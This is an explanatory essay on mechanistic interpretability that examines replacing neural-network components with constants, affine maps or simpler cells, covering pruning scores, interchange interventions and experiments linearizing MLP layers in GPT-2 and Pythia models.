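# Replacing parts of a neural network with simpler ones: does what it learned survive?

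## What is replaced, and what it means for learning to survive

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. Nobody writes down the method the finished network follows, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then check the proposal. One check it lists is to build a substitute. If researchers have understood what a part contributes, they should be able to replace it with something much simpler that contributes the same thing.

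NeuroSAT is a network trained to tell whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that it tracks a quantity also used in human-designed algorithms for this task, the number of the formula's clauses that depend on one variable alone. They then replaced the cell that updates the network's memory with a simpler one. Even if the simpler network solves just as many formulas, it is not obvious that it still uses this count. The count might have vanished from the internal state, or it might still be there but have no effect, with the network reaching its answer another way.

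A component is any part of a network that a researcher can replace on its own, such as a single unit, a layer, a normalization step, an attention head, or a recurrent cell. The replacement is a simpler function, such as a constant, a weighted sum of other values, or a cell with fewer nonlinear steps. Ablation is a special case where the researcher removes the component or fixes its output, often at zero or at its average, so that it no longer responds to the input.

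People replace parts of a network for different reasons, and the reason determines what has to survive. Some want to test an interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of Cammarata and colleagues, who tested their account of how an image network detects curves by replacing the learned parts with simple handcrafted ones. Others want a network that is easier to analyze, which is one motive for removing the normalization steps from the language model GPT-2, as in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a more ambitious version, in which researchers study a small model and apply the results to a large one. This depends on the two models sharing an interpretation.

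Replacing parts of a network can also compress it. When a unit's output is constant, the next layer can absorb it into its own constant term, and the unit can be removed. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, argues that pruning a network and interpreting it involve much the same operation and differ mainly in the standard of fidelity. For pruning, the smaller network should perform as well on the task. Interpretation has the much stricter requirement that it also respond as the original would when someone changes its internal state.

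### The parts of a network

A network represents information as vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding is the vector that represents one item, such as a word or a variable in a formula. A hidden state is a vector the network computes partway to its answer, and each number in it is the output of one unit.

An ordinary layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias), and passes every entry of the result through an activation function, a simple curve such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The multiplication and addition alone form an affine map. Two affine maps in a row are equivalent to one, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is (W₂W₁)x plus a constant, so without activation functions a deep network could do no more than a single affine map. A researcher who replaces a nonlinear component with an affine map is guessing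 that the component computed little more than a weighted sum.

A recurrent neural network, or RNN, works in steps and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. In the plain version that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, set out, the update is

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

where hₜ₋₁ is the old hidden state, xₜ the new input, U and W two weight matrices that stay the same at every step, and g an activation function. The long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, has more machinery. It contains gates, which are learned filters on what the cell keeps and what it lets through. Smith (2026), in *Natural Language Processing*, lists its operations as forgetting some of the past context, extracting information from the hidden state and the current input, and selecting what to add. By the count of Shoham and colleagues, an LSTM update has five nonlinear activations and the plain cell has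 one.

The transformer, the standard architecture of large language models, handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the bookkeeping for one layer, or block:

new h = old h + attention update + MLP update

Attention brings in information from other positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the positions and takes a weighted sum of their contributions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) is a small network of ordinary layers that works on each position separately. Because both only add their outputs to the stream, a researcher can replace either output with zero, a constant, or an affine function of the stream and see what happens.

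In GPT-2, both of them receive the stream after a normalization step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes the step nonlinear because the divisor changes with the vector. There is one more normalization before the final readout, where a matrix turns the last vector into a number for every token in the vocabulary and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities.

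### Score, concept and mechanism

The score is a number that measures success at the task, such as the share of formulas solved. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20, the loss at that position is ln 20, or about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, as though the model were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. A rise of 0.02 in the loss increases perplexity by about 2 percent, whatever the starting point.

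A concept is a quantity that means something to people and that they can read from the network's internal state. Shoham and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the information must also help solve the task, be teachable to another solver, and contain nothing redundant.

Researchers can look for concepts by computing principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the vectors vary together. When two directions account for nearly all the variation, a two-dimensional plot is enough to display embeddings of 128 numbers each. The method needs no labels, but someone still has to recognize what each direction corresponds to, and a direction with large variance may have little effect on the output.

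A probe starts from the concept instead. It is a small model, often linear, trained to predict the concept's value from the hidden state. If a linear probe succeeds, the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, but the network may not use that direction. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations and can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

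The mechanism is the sequence of internal steps by which the network turns its input into its output, including how those steps respond to intervention. Two networks can have the same score but different mechanisms. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. A "counting" network might check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answer yes if only the first holds. A "pattern" network might check for "only a" and "only b", and answer yes if it finds either.

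| a | b | XOR | Counting: at least one | Counting: both | Pattern: only a | Pattern: only b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on all four possible inputs, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. However, a probe of their internal values for "both inputs are true" succeeds on the counting network and must fail on the pattern network, whose internal values are 0 and 0 both when the two inputs are true and when they are false. Replacing the counting steps with the pattern steps would therefore preserve accuracy but change the mechanism, and the network would no longer represent whether both inputs are true.

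A concept can also survive in a network that doesn't use it. If we add a third internal unit that computes "both are true" to the pattern network and set the weight on that unit's output to zero, the probe succeeds perfectly even though the unit doesn't affect the network's output.

Larger networks can also reach similar scores through different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their designs sort the list, and the other two rely on the fact that a missing number forces a duplicate. They generated 100 variants of each design, and all 600 scored above 96 percent.

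An interchange intervention can expose differences of this kind. The researcher runs the network on a source input, copies part of its internal state into a run on a base input, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. In the XOR example, suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1), and the researcher copies the first internal value. In the counting network, "at least one" becomes 1 while "both" stays at 0, so the answer changes to yes. In the pattern network, the copied value is 0, the same as the value it replaces, so the answer stays at no. The network also produces the copied values itself, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that interventions limited to such values may be the more natural choice for neural networks.

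Trained networks seldom keep one idea in one unit, which complicates the test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-unit network that computes "x₁ and x₂" without error. Its units are roughly h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. If h₁ carried the first input and h₂ the second, copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would produce "true", because both inputs would then count as 1. But the copied h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false".

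So a network with perfect accuracy fails the test because the proposal is wrong about where to look. The weights only rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back, makes the exchange and then restores the rotation, the network behaves as predicted. A failed interchange test is evidence against one mapping between the steps of an algorithm and the places in a network.

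Passing a test is also limited evidence for a proposed mechanism, because different mechanisms can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They counted 56 formulas for XOR using AND, OR and negation, up to a nesting depth of three. They tried two of these on the network, and both got perfect interchange scores, under 159 different mappings in all. They concede that larger models may have less of this problem, but think someone would have to show it. Until then, "the mechanism survived" is best read as "this proposed mechanism, at this place in the network, passed these tests".

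### Three ways to make the exchange

Saying that a network "does not need" a component can mean that the network scores about as well without it, that the original network never used it, or that the simplified network still computes its answers in the same way. Which of these an experiment can support depends heavily on what the researcher does with the other weights.

In a direct swap, the researcher replaces a component in the trained network and changes nothing else, to test what that particular network relies on. If the score collapses, the remaining weights depended on something that the component supplied and the replacement does not. But some of the damage may come from the disturbance itself. Sharkey and colleagues warn that perturbations can push a model outside its training conditions and cause unusual behavior. If replacing an MLP with an affine map does no harm, the MLP may still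 matter a great deal, because the swap shows only that its nonlinearity was not needed on the inputs tested. Even when ablating a component does no harm, the network may have been using it, because backup components can take over once it is gone.

In a swap with fine-tuning, the researcher replaces the component and then trains the rest of the network further. This tests whether the network can learn to do without the component, which is often what an engineer wants to know. It reveals much less about what the original network was doing, because other weights may have taken over the component's function during fine-tuning. Asiaee used several methods to choose which units to prune from the last feed-forward block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image-recognition transformer, and gave all the pruned networks matched fine-tuning. Every method ended within 0.7 percentage points of the 84.62 percent baseline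 accuracy, and so did random pruning. Random pruning uses no knowledge of what the units do, so the recovered accuracy is hardly evidence that the other methods had found the right ones.

Fine-tuning also changes the score, since more training can improve a network whether or not it has been simplified. A matched control accounts for this by keeping the original architecture and going through the same further training as the simplified network. In the GPT-2 work, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the control models keep their normalization and train for the same number of steps on the same learning-rate schedule. Comparing the simplified model with this control isolates the effect of removing the component, which a comparison with the untouched original would mix with the benefit of extra training.

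In retraining, the researcher builds the simpler architecture and trains it from random initial weights. The result can show whether the task leads a simpler network to the same solution. It cannot show what the old network relied on, because only the task and perhaps the training data carry over. If the simpler network learns the same concept, that is some evidence that the concept comes from the task and the training rather than from the missing component. A fair comparison would also include new runs of the original architecture, because networks with the same design can reach different solutions from different starting weights.

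When retraining fails, the simpler architecture may be unable to express the solution, or ordinary training may be unable to find it. Teacher-student training, in which the simpler network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal states of the existing network (the teacher), helps to distinguish these possibilities. If it succeeds where ordinary retraining failed, the simpler network was capable of expressing the solution. But any concept that then appears in the simpler network may have come from the teacher, so its presence doesn't show that the network would have learned it from the task alone.

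## Choosing the component and its replacement

A researcher first has to choose which component to replace and what to replace it with. Replacements range roughly from zero, which keeps nothing of the component, to a simpler nonlinear unit, which may keep nearly all of it. Asiaee's framework, causal mechanism reduction, treats constant and affine replacements in one formalism. It represents a trained network as a system of equations, one for each unit, and replaces some of them with constants or with affine functions of the remaining units. The result is an ordinary, smaller network, which researchers can compare with the original through interchange interventions.

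### From zero to a simpler nonlinear unit

Replacing a unit's output with zero removes both its variation across inputs and its average. The average carries no information about any particular input, but the later layers learned their weights with it present. If a unit's output is always close to 5, replacing it with 0 removes almost no information but shifts every sum the next layer computes.

The mean removes the variation and leaves the unit's typical contribution. It also costs nothing to run, because the next layer can absorb any constant into its bias. Suppose that layer computes Wa + b, where a is the vector of activations (the units' outputs) and Wⱼ is the column of W that multiplies unit j. With the unit fixed at c, its contribution is cWⱼ on every input, so the researcher can delete the unit and its column and replace b with

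b′ = b + cWⱼ

This step, called bias folding, is exact. All the error comes from treating the unit as constant in the first place.

Replacing units with their mean can preserve much more accuracy than replacing them with zero. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, removed half of the hidden units in the MLPs of DeiT-Base, a larger version of DeiT-Tiny. Accuracy fell from 81.73 percent to 26.04 percent when nothing replaced the units, and to 66.40 percent when their means were folded into the next layer's bias. Ten epochs of fine-tuning (passes through the training data) nearly eliminated the difference, bringing the networks to 80.62 and 80.99 percent respectively.

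Replacing a component with a constant other than its mean sometimes does less damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) search for the least damaging constant by gradient descent, generally starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the same procedure. The choice of constant matters most in ablation experiments, which use the damage to measure a component's importance.

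Replacing a unit with an affine function of the kept units preserves part of its variation. If two units usually rise and fall together, a scaled version of one can replace the other. The researcher records activations on some calibration inputs, fits the activation of removed unit j as θ₀ + θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … by least squares, and folds this in too. The outgoing weights of kept unit k change by θₖWⱼ and the bias by θ₀Wⱼ. According to *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024), this loses only the part of the activation that the kept units can't linearly explain. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) fits the coefficients by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, and trains none of the network's own weights. *Neuron Merging* (2020) instead approximates the layer's weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones.

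A linear map fitted to the whole component replaces everything between the component's input and its output. It keeps whatever the component computed as a weighted sum of its inputs and removes interactions between them. How much of the output's variance it captures depends on the function. For a component that computes "x₁ and x₂", with all four input pairs equally common, the best affine fit is ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. For XOR, the best fit is the constant ½, which accounts for none of the variance.

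Sometimes a simpler replacement can match the original component exactly. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a unit whose input never changes sign is stable: it always acts as an affine map or always outputs zero. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) proves that when every unit in a layer is stable, the layer can be removed and its computation folded into the next layer's weights and bias. When some units are not stable, researchers can still fit an approximate map, as they have for the MLPs of language models.

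A simpler nonlinear unit, such as a plain recurrent cell in place of an LSTM, can still respond to combinations of inputs. No formula gives its best weights, so the researcher has to train it.

A constant is an affine function with all its slopes at zero, so an ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept cannot do worse than the mean on the data used to fit it, but it can on new data. Asiaee found that the accuracy of the affine version of a small image classifier rose from 86.37 to 87.25 percent as the number of calibration images increased from 500 to 10,000, which suggests some overfitting with the smaller samples.

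### The risk of a replacement

A researcher who wants to rank hundreds of units needs an estimate of the damage that doesn't require a separate run of the modified network for every candidate. Let aₛ be the unit's activation on input s. Replacing it with c changes it by c − aₛ. For small changes, the loss on that input changes by roughly its slope times the change, plus half its curvature times the square of the change. Asiaee averages this over n calibration inputs to get the second-order risk:

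Δ(c) ≈ (1/n) Σₛ [gₛ(c − aₛ) + ½hₛ(c − aₛ)²]

Here gₛ and hₛ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. As long as the curvatures sum to a positive number, the risk is lowest at

c* = (Σₛ hₛaₛ − Σₛ gₛ) / Σₛ hₛ

This is a weighted mean, in which inputs with more curvature count for more, corrected for any overall slope.

If gₛ is zero on every input and hₛ has the same value α for every input and every unit in the layer, then c* is the plain mean of the activation, and the risk is α/2 times its variance. Ranking units by risk is then the same as ranking them by variance, which is the rule Berisha and colleagues use. Their shorter argument for the rule is that the variance is, by definition, the average squared error of replacing a unit with its mean.

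Both assumptions are strong. Training reduces the average loss but need not flatten the loss on each example. A shared α is even harder to justify, because a unit with large outgoing weights affects the later layers more for the same change in activation.

Where researchers measure the variance also matters. When Berisha and colleagues measured it after the activation function, DeiT-Base's accuracy was 66.40 percent, but it fell to 0.43 percent when they measured it before. The model's activation function, GELU, maps many negative inputs to a narrow range just below zero, so a unit's input can vary a great deal while its output barely changes.

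Asiaee's second score replaces the loss with the distortion of the logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. If the unit feeds the logits directly, replacing it with c moves them by Wⱼ(c − aₛ). The squared length of that change is ‖Wⱼ‖²(c − aₛ)², where ‖Wⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The mean again minimizes the average, which leaves

score = variance × ‖Wⱼ‖²

For units deeper in the network, this measures the distortion of the next layer's input, which is only a stand-in for the logits. The formula comes from an earlier paper, *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it as a quick-to-compute approximation to the error in a layer's output. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) builds on it.

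### Rescaling a unit without changing the network

The two scores can disagree about which unit to remove. Suppose unit 1 has activations 1 and 3 on two inputs and outgoing weights (3, 4). Unit 2 has activations 0 and 4 on the same inputs and outgoing weights (1, 0). Now suppose we multiply unit 1's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10.

| | Activations | Variance | Outgoing weights | Squared norm | Variance × squared norm |
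|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1, 3 | 1 | (3, 4) | 25 | 25 |
| Unit 1, rescaled | 10, 30 | 100 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | 25 |
| Unit 2 | 0, 4 | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |

The rescaled unit sends the same values to the next layer, so the network's function is unchanged. But the rescaling changes which unit has the lower variance, so the variance score would choose unit 2 first instead of unit 1. The second score picks unit 2 both before and after the rescaling.

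We can check which unit is better to replace by replacing each with its mean. Unit 1 contributes (3, 4) on one input and (9, 12) on the other, and its mean contributes (6, 8). On each input the error is therefore 3 in one direction and 4 in the other, which gives a squared error of 25. For unit 2 the squared error is 4. Replacing unit 2 causes less error, but choosing by variance led us to it only after an arbitrary change of scale.

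In a ReLU network this rescaling is always possible, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Asiaee tested the effect on a small image classifier with 256 units in its last hidden layer. The test rescaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and adjusted its outgoing weights to match. Asiaee then used each score to choose half of the units to keep, once in the original network and once in the rescaled one. Overlap was the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Two random halves share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three quarters, so the overlap expected by chance is about one third.

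With variance the overlap was 0.35, no better than chance. With variance times squared norm it was 1.0 in every run. In ResNet-56, a larger network, the two overlaps were 0.37 and 1.0. The perfect scores follow from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms them. The drop in overlap for variance is more informative. Even with milder factors, between 0.1 and 10, that overlap was only 0.37 in the small classifier.

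It's less clear whether this matters in practice, since nobody rescales the units of a trained network at random. When An and colleagues removed half of the language model LLaMA-7B without retraining, its perplexity rose from 12.62 to 31.80 with the weighted score and 33.33 with plain variance. When every layer and module lost the same share, plain variance did slightly better (55.41 against 57.57). The rescaling also isn't exact for GELU units such as those in DeiT. The strongest argument against variance is therefore one of principle. If two networks compute the same function, a measure of a unit's contribution to that function should give the same score in both.

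The weighted score doesn't fully meet that standard either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists other changes that leave a network's function intact, including duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. If we do this to unit 1, each copy has a score of 6.25. If we then do it to both copies, we get four with scores of about 1.56 each, all below unit 2's score of 4. Those four scores sum to 6.25, but replacing all four copies with their means still causes a squared error of 25, because their errors are in the same direction and add up. An affine replacement would cause no error here, since any one copy can predict the others.

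Adding up single-unit scores is safe only if the units' effects don't interact. In the small classifier they interacted heavily. Asiaee found that in random blocks of 32 units, the terms linking different units had, on average, 85 percent of the norm of the whole curvature matrix. Removing units in two stages and recomputing the loss-based scores in between slightly raised agreement under interchange interventions, from 58.4 to 61.4 percent when half of the units remained.

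### Accuracy as a judge of the choice

In the DeiT-Tiny experiment, all methods ended within 0.7 percentage points of the 84.62 percent baseline, and the individual results make accuracy look even less useful for comparing them. Asiaee kept three quarters, half or a quarter of the hidden units in the last feed-forward block, using six ways of choosing or replacing units. Only one of the 18 resulting networks finished below the baseline. The baseline was measured before the ten extra epochs of fine-tuning, which may explain why removing units appeared to help. The best result, 85.30 percent, came from keeping a random quarter of the units. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

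The affine replacements show that fine-tuning can hide a large drop in accuracy. They left the network with between 2.6 and 4.4 percent accuracy on a 100-class task before fine-tuning, and between 84.70 and 85.16 percent after it. A researcher who looked only at the final accuracy could not distinguish them from replacements that had preserved the network's behavior from the start.

Measuring accuracy before fine-tuning is more informative, but only if the removed units affected accuracy. In DeiT-Tiny, choosing units at random worked about as well as using the variance scores even before fine-tuning, with all accuracies between 83.2 and 84.6 percent. Berisha and colleagues pruned much more heavily, removing half of the hidden units across all the MLPs of DeiT-Base. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 0.37 percent when units were chosen by the size of their weights, 53.24 percent with SNIP (a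 method based on gradients), and 66.40 percent with variance. Fine-tuning raised these to 78.88, 80.40 and 80.99 percent, narrowing the gap between the best and worst methods from 66 points to about two.

Pruning by weight size, like pruning by variance, depends on arbitrary scaling, and accuracy can also fail to reveal this. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes an alternative that rescaling cannot affect, and reports that it matches the accuracy of weight-size pruning on image networks. Good accuracy therefore shows little more than that a choice was workable for the task.

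### From output distortion to interchange agreement

Interchange interventions are a harder test. In each trial, Asiaee replaced a random selection of the original network's activations with those from another input, made the matching change in the reduced network, and checked whether both networks chose the same class. A bound relates how often the networks agree to how much the logits are distorted.

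Call the gap between the original network's highest logit and its runner-up the margin, and suppose it is at least g in every trial. For the reduced network to choose a different class, some other logit has to catch up with the leader, so at least one logit must move by g/2 or more. Let D be the average, over trials, of the squared distance between the two networks' logits. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average D can reach (g/2)² in at most a fraction 4D/g² of trials. Agreement is therefore at least

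1 − 4D/g²

With D = 0.01 and g = 1, the networks must agree in at least 96 percent of trials.

The guarantee weakens quickly as D grows, and with the same margin it reaches zero at D = 0.25, which is consistent with any outcome. A single near-tie among the trials also makes it uninformative, because g must then be close to zero. Asiaee's general version allows for near-ties by subtracting the share of trials with small margins. If 5 percent of trials have a margin of 1 or less, the guarantee at D = 0.01 drops from 96 to 91 percent.

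D also has to be the total over all the logits. An average of 0.01 per logit across ten classes gives D = 0.1, so the guarantee is only 60 percent. D has to come from trials with interventions, but the weighted-variance score comes from ordinary runs, one unit at a time, so a low score doesn't provide the D that the bound requires.

The measured agreement in the small image classifier, without fine-tuning, was as follows.

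| Units kept | Variance × squared norm | Variance | Loss-based constants | Random choice | Affine replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 85.8% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| Half | 67.5% | 66.6% | 58.2% | 53.8% | 28.2% |
| One quarter | 48.3% | 45.6% | 45.5% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Choosing by either variance score beats choosing at random by about 8 to 14 points. The difference between the two scores is much smaller, and Asiaee reports that it was not statistically significant at the first two sizes. On ResNet-56, the gap was similarly small, at less than one point. The gap became large only after the random rescaling, when the weighted score led by 13 points with half the units kept.

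On handwritten digits, the same kind of test revealed differences between reduced networks with nearly the same accuracy. With 384 of 512 units kept by the weighted score, the reduced network classified 98.1 percent of test images correctly and agreed with the original in 95.2 percent of interchange trials. With 256 units kept, accuracy was 98.0 percent, but agreement fell to 78.2 percent, so the extra cut considerably altered how the network responded to changes in its internal state.

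The affine replacement's poor results are more surprising, because it is the most flexible option in the table. Asiaee suggests that it can overfit the calibration data. Another possible reason is that it turns a correlation between units into a dependence. Copying a new value into one unit of the original network doesn't change the other units in that layer, but in the reduced network it also changes the stand-ins for removed units, because they are computed from the kept ones.

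Affine replacement isn't always worse than using constants, though. In an earlier version of the digits experiment, with only 64 units kept and 16 of them used to predict each removed unit, affine replacement gave 5.9 points higher accuracy than constants and chose the same class as the original network 5.1 points more often. But its output probabilities were further from the original's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence 1.18 higher than with constants.

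## Replacing a component without further training

A direct swap leaves every other weight in the network unchanged. MLPs are convenient to swap because each one is a function from one vector to another. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaces MLPs with linear maps in six language models, two from the GPT-2 family and four from the newer Pythia family. It is a single-author preprint, and some of its conclusions are stronger than its results support.

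### Fitting a linear map to an MLP

For each layer, Balogh ran the intact model on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded each vector that entered the MLP and the vector that came out. Balogh then found the matrix W and bias b for which Wx + b came closest to the recorded outputs, where x is the input vector. Balogh put this map in the MLP's place and measured perplexity on held-out text from the same collection. In GPT-2 Medium, where the vectors have 1,024 entries, the map has about 1 million weights, compared with 8.4 million in the MLP.

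The fit uses ridge regression because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Ordinary least squares multiplies by 1/s, where s measures how much the recorded inputs vary along a direction, so chance correlations along a direction with almost no variation produce huge weights. Ridge regression multiplies by s/(s² + λ) instead, and Balogh set λ to 0.01. Both factors are about 0.1 when s = 10, but when s = 0.001 the ordinary factor is 1,000 and the ridge factor is still about 0.1.

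Deleting the activation function would also turn the MLP into an affine map, but usually a much worse one. For a single ReLU unit whose input x follows a standard normal distribution, deleting the activation makes the output x, with an average squared error of 0.50. Replacing the unit with its mean output lowers the error to 0.34. The best affine fit, roughly 0.5x + 0.4, lowers it to 0.09, because the smaller slope accounts for the unit outputting zero half of the time.

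Balogh replaced one layer at a time and found large differences, both between layers and between models.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
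| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing layer 10 adds about 0.02 to the cross-entropy loss, and replacing layer 0 adds 1.8. Replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 worsens performance by less than 4 percent. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with this little damage, but in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, even the least damaging replacements tested worsened performance by about twice as much.

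It's unclear why GPT-2 is easier to linearize than Pythia. Balogh suggests that attention in GPT-2 finishes before the MLP starts, whereas in Pythia both receive the same input, so the MLP has to do more by itself. The two families also encode word positions differently, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 Large is smaller than Pythia-1B and much easier to linearize.

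Even if replacing an MLP with the fitted linear map raises the model's loss a lot, a different linear map might do less damage. The regression minimizes the error in the MLP's output rather than the loss itself, and it has limited data. In Pythia-2.8B, it has to estimate 2,561 coefficients for each output dimension from 10,000 tokens.

A small drop in performance could also have two explanations. The MLP may be close to linear on ordinary text, or it may contribute so little to the residual stream that almost any replacement would do. Replacing the MLP with its mean output would help distinguish them. If that also reduced performance by 2 percent, the linear map's result would be weak evidence that the MLP is close to linear. Balogh doesn't report that comparison.

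### Choosing between the map and the MLP

Instead of using the map everywhere, Balogh also trained a gate to choose between the map and the MLP at each position. The training data came from running the model both ways and recording

δ = loss with the map − loss with the MLP

at every position. Positions with δ at or below the median got the label "map is fine", and the rest got the label "needs the MLP". The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, which amounts to a weighted sum and a threshold.

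In the GPT-2 models, gates sent 25 to 56 percent of positions to the map while raising perplexity by less than 1 percent. But they were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of position. Given a random position of each kind, the gates ranked the pair correctly 54 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A poor gate can work because most mistakes barely raise the loss. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003, but the 95th percentile is 0.45. So for one token in twenty, the swap cuts the probability of the correct token by at least 36 percent. These tokens alone add at least 0.0225 to the average loss, about as much as the total increase from replacing a layer in this part of the model. The gate only has to avoid the swap on enough of these tokens. The skew also means that a small number of predictions can get much worse even when perplexity rises by only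 2 percent.

Function words such as "the" and "of" did not need the MLP noticeably more than other words, so a simple list of them could not replace the gate in identifying difficult positions. The correlation between being a function word and δ was only 0.002 at layer 1 and 0.05 at layer 23, even though the gate's weights correlated with whether a token was a function word.

Balogh tested the idea more directly by listing 221 tokens that appeared at least ten times in one part of WikiText and had an average δ above 0.05 at layer 12. In another part of WikiText, 149 of them appeared often enough to check. Only 47 of those still had an average δ above 0.05, and for 40 the map was better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's δ in the two samples was 0.041. On LAMBADA, a dataset of passages from fiction, it was −0.062.

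This rules out these lists as a practical shortcut, but it's weaker evidence that the token's identity is irrelevant. A token can make the list with nine values of zero and one slightly above 0.5, and values of at least 0.45 occur at one position in twenty. Some tokens were therefore probably listed because of a single bad case that there was no reason to expect again.

Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity is "fully contextual", and supports this by training one gate on the token's embedding and another on everything that context had added to it. At layer 23, the context gate ranked 60.5 percent of pairs correctly and the token gate 56.7 percent. At layer 12, however, neither gate predicted much, and the context gate was barely better, at 57.5 percent compared with 56.8.

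The best of the four gate designs beat the original model at 4 of GPT-2 Medium's 23 tested layers. The largest improvement was 0.10 percent, or 0.001 in the loss, measured on 12,000 tokens. With 23 layers and four designs to choose from, a few improvements of this size could easily arise by chance.

### From one layer to several

Replacing several layers raises perplexity much more than the single-layer results suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by between 1.6 and 2.5 percent. If the layers' effects on the loss simply added together, replacing four of these layers would raise perplexity by at most about 10 percent, and replacing twelve by at most 34 percent. Balogh measured increases of 17.9 percent for four layers and 246 percent for twelve.

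These measurements used different text from the single-layer ones, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in text is unlikely to explain the gap at twelve layers. More likely, the errors compound. A map fitted to inputs from the intact network receives different inputs once the layers before it are also maps, and it passes its own errors on to the next one. Twelve layers that can each nearly be replaced alone therefore can't necessarily all be replaced together.

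Balogh's boldest claim is that some of the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". As evidence, Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13, which raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09, and then fine-tuned the model. After 2,000 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 20.64, 10.2 percent below the original. With continued training the improvement reached 13.5 percent, but the matched control, which kept all its MLPs, improved more, by 14.8 percent.

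The linear version was better than the original but worse than the control. Even after its longer training, its perplexity was about 1.5 percent higher than the control's. If the MLPs had been harmful, removing them should have produced a better model than the control.

Only a third version beat the control, with an improvement of 17.3 percent. It kept the four MLPs alongside the linear maps and learned how to mix them, giving the MLPs an average weight of about 36 percent. Because the control has no linear maps, the advantage might come from adding them rather than from reducing the nonlinearity. A fairer test would give the control an extra linear path too. The result shows that mixing the two can help, but it gives no reason to think the network would do better without the MLPs.

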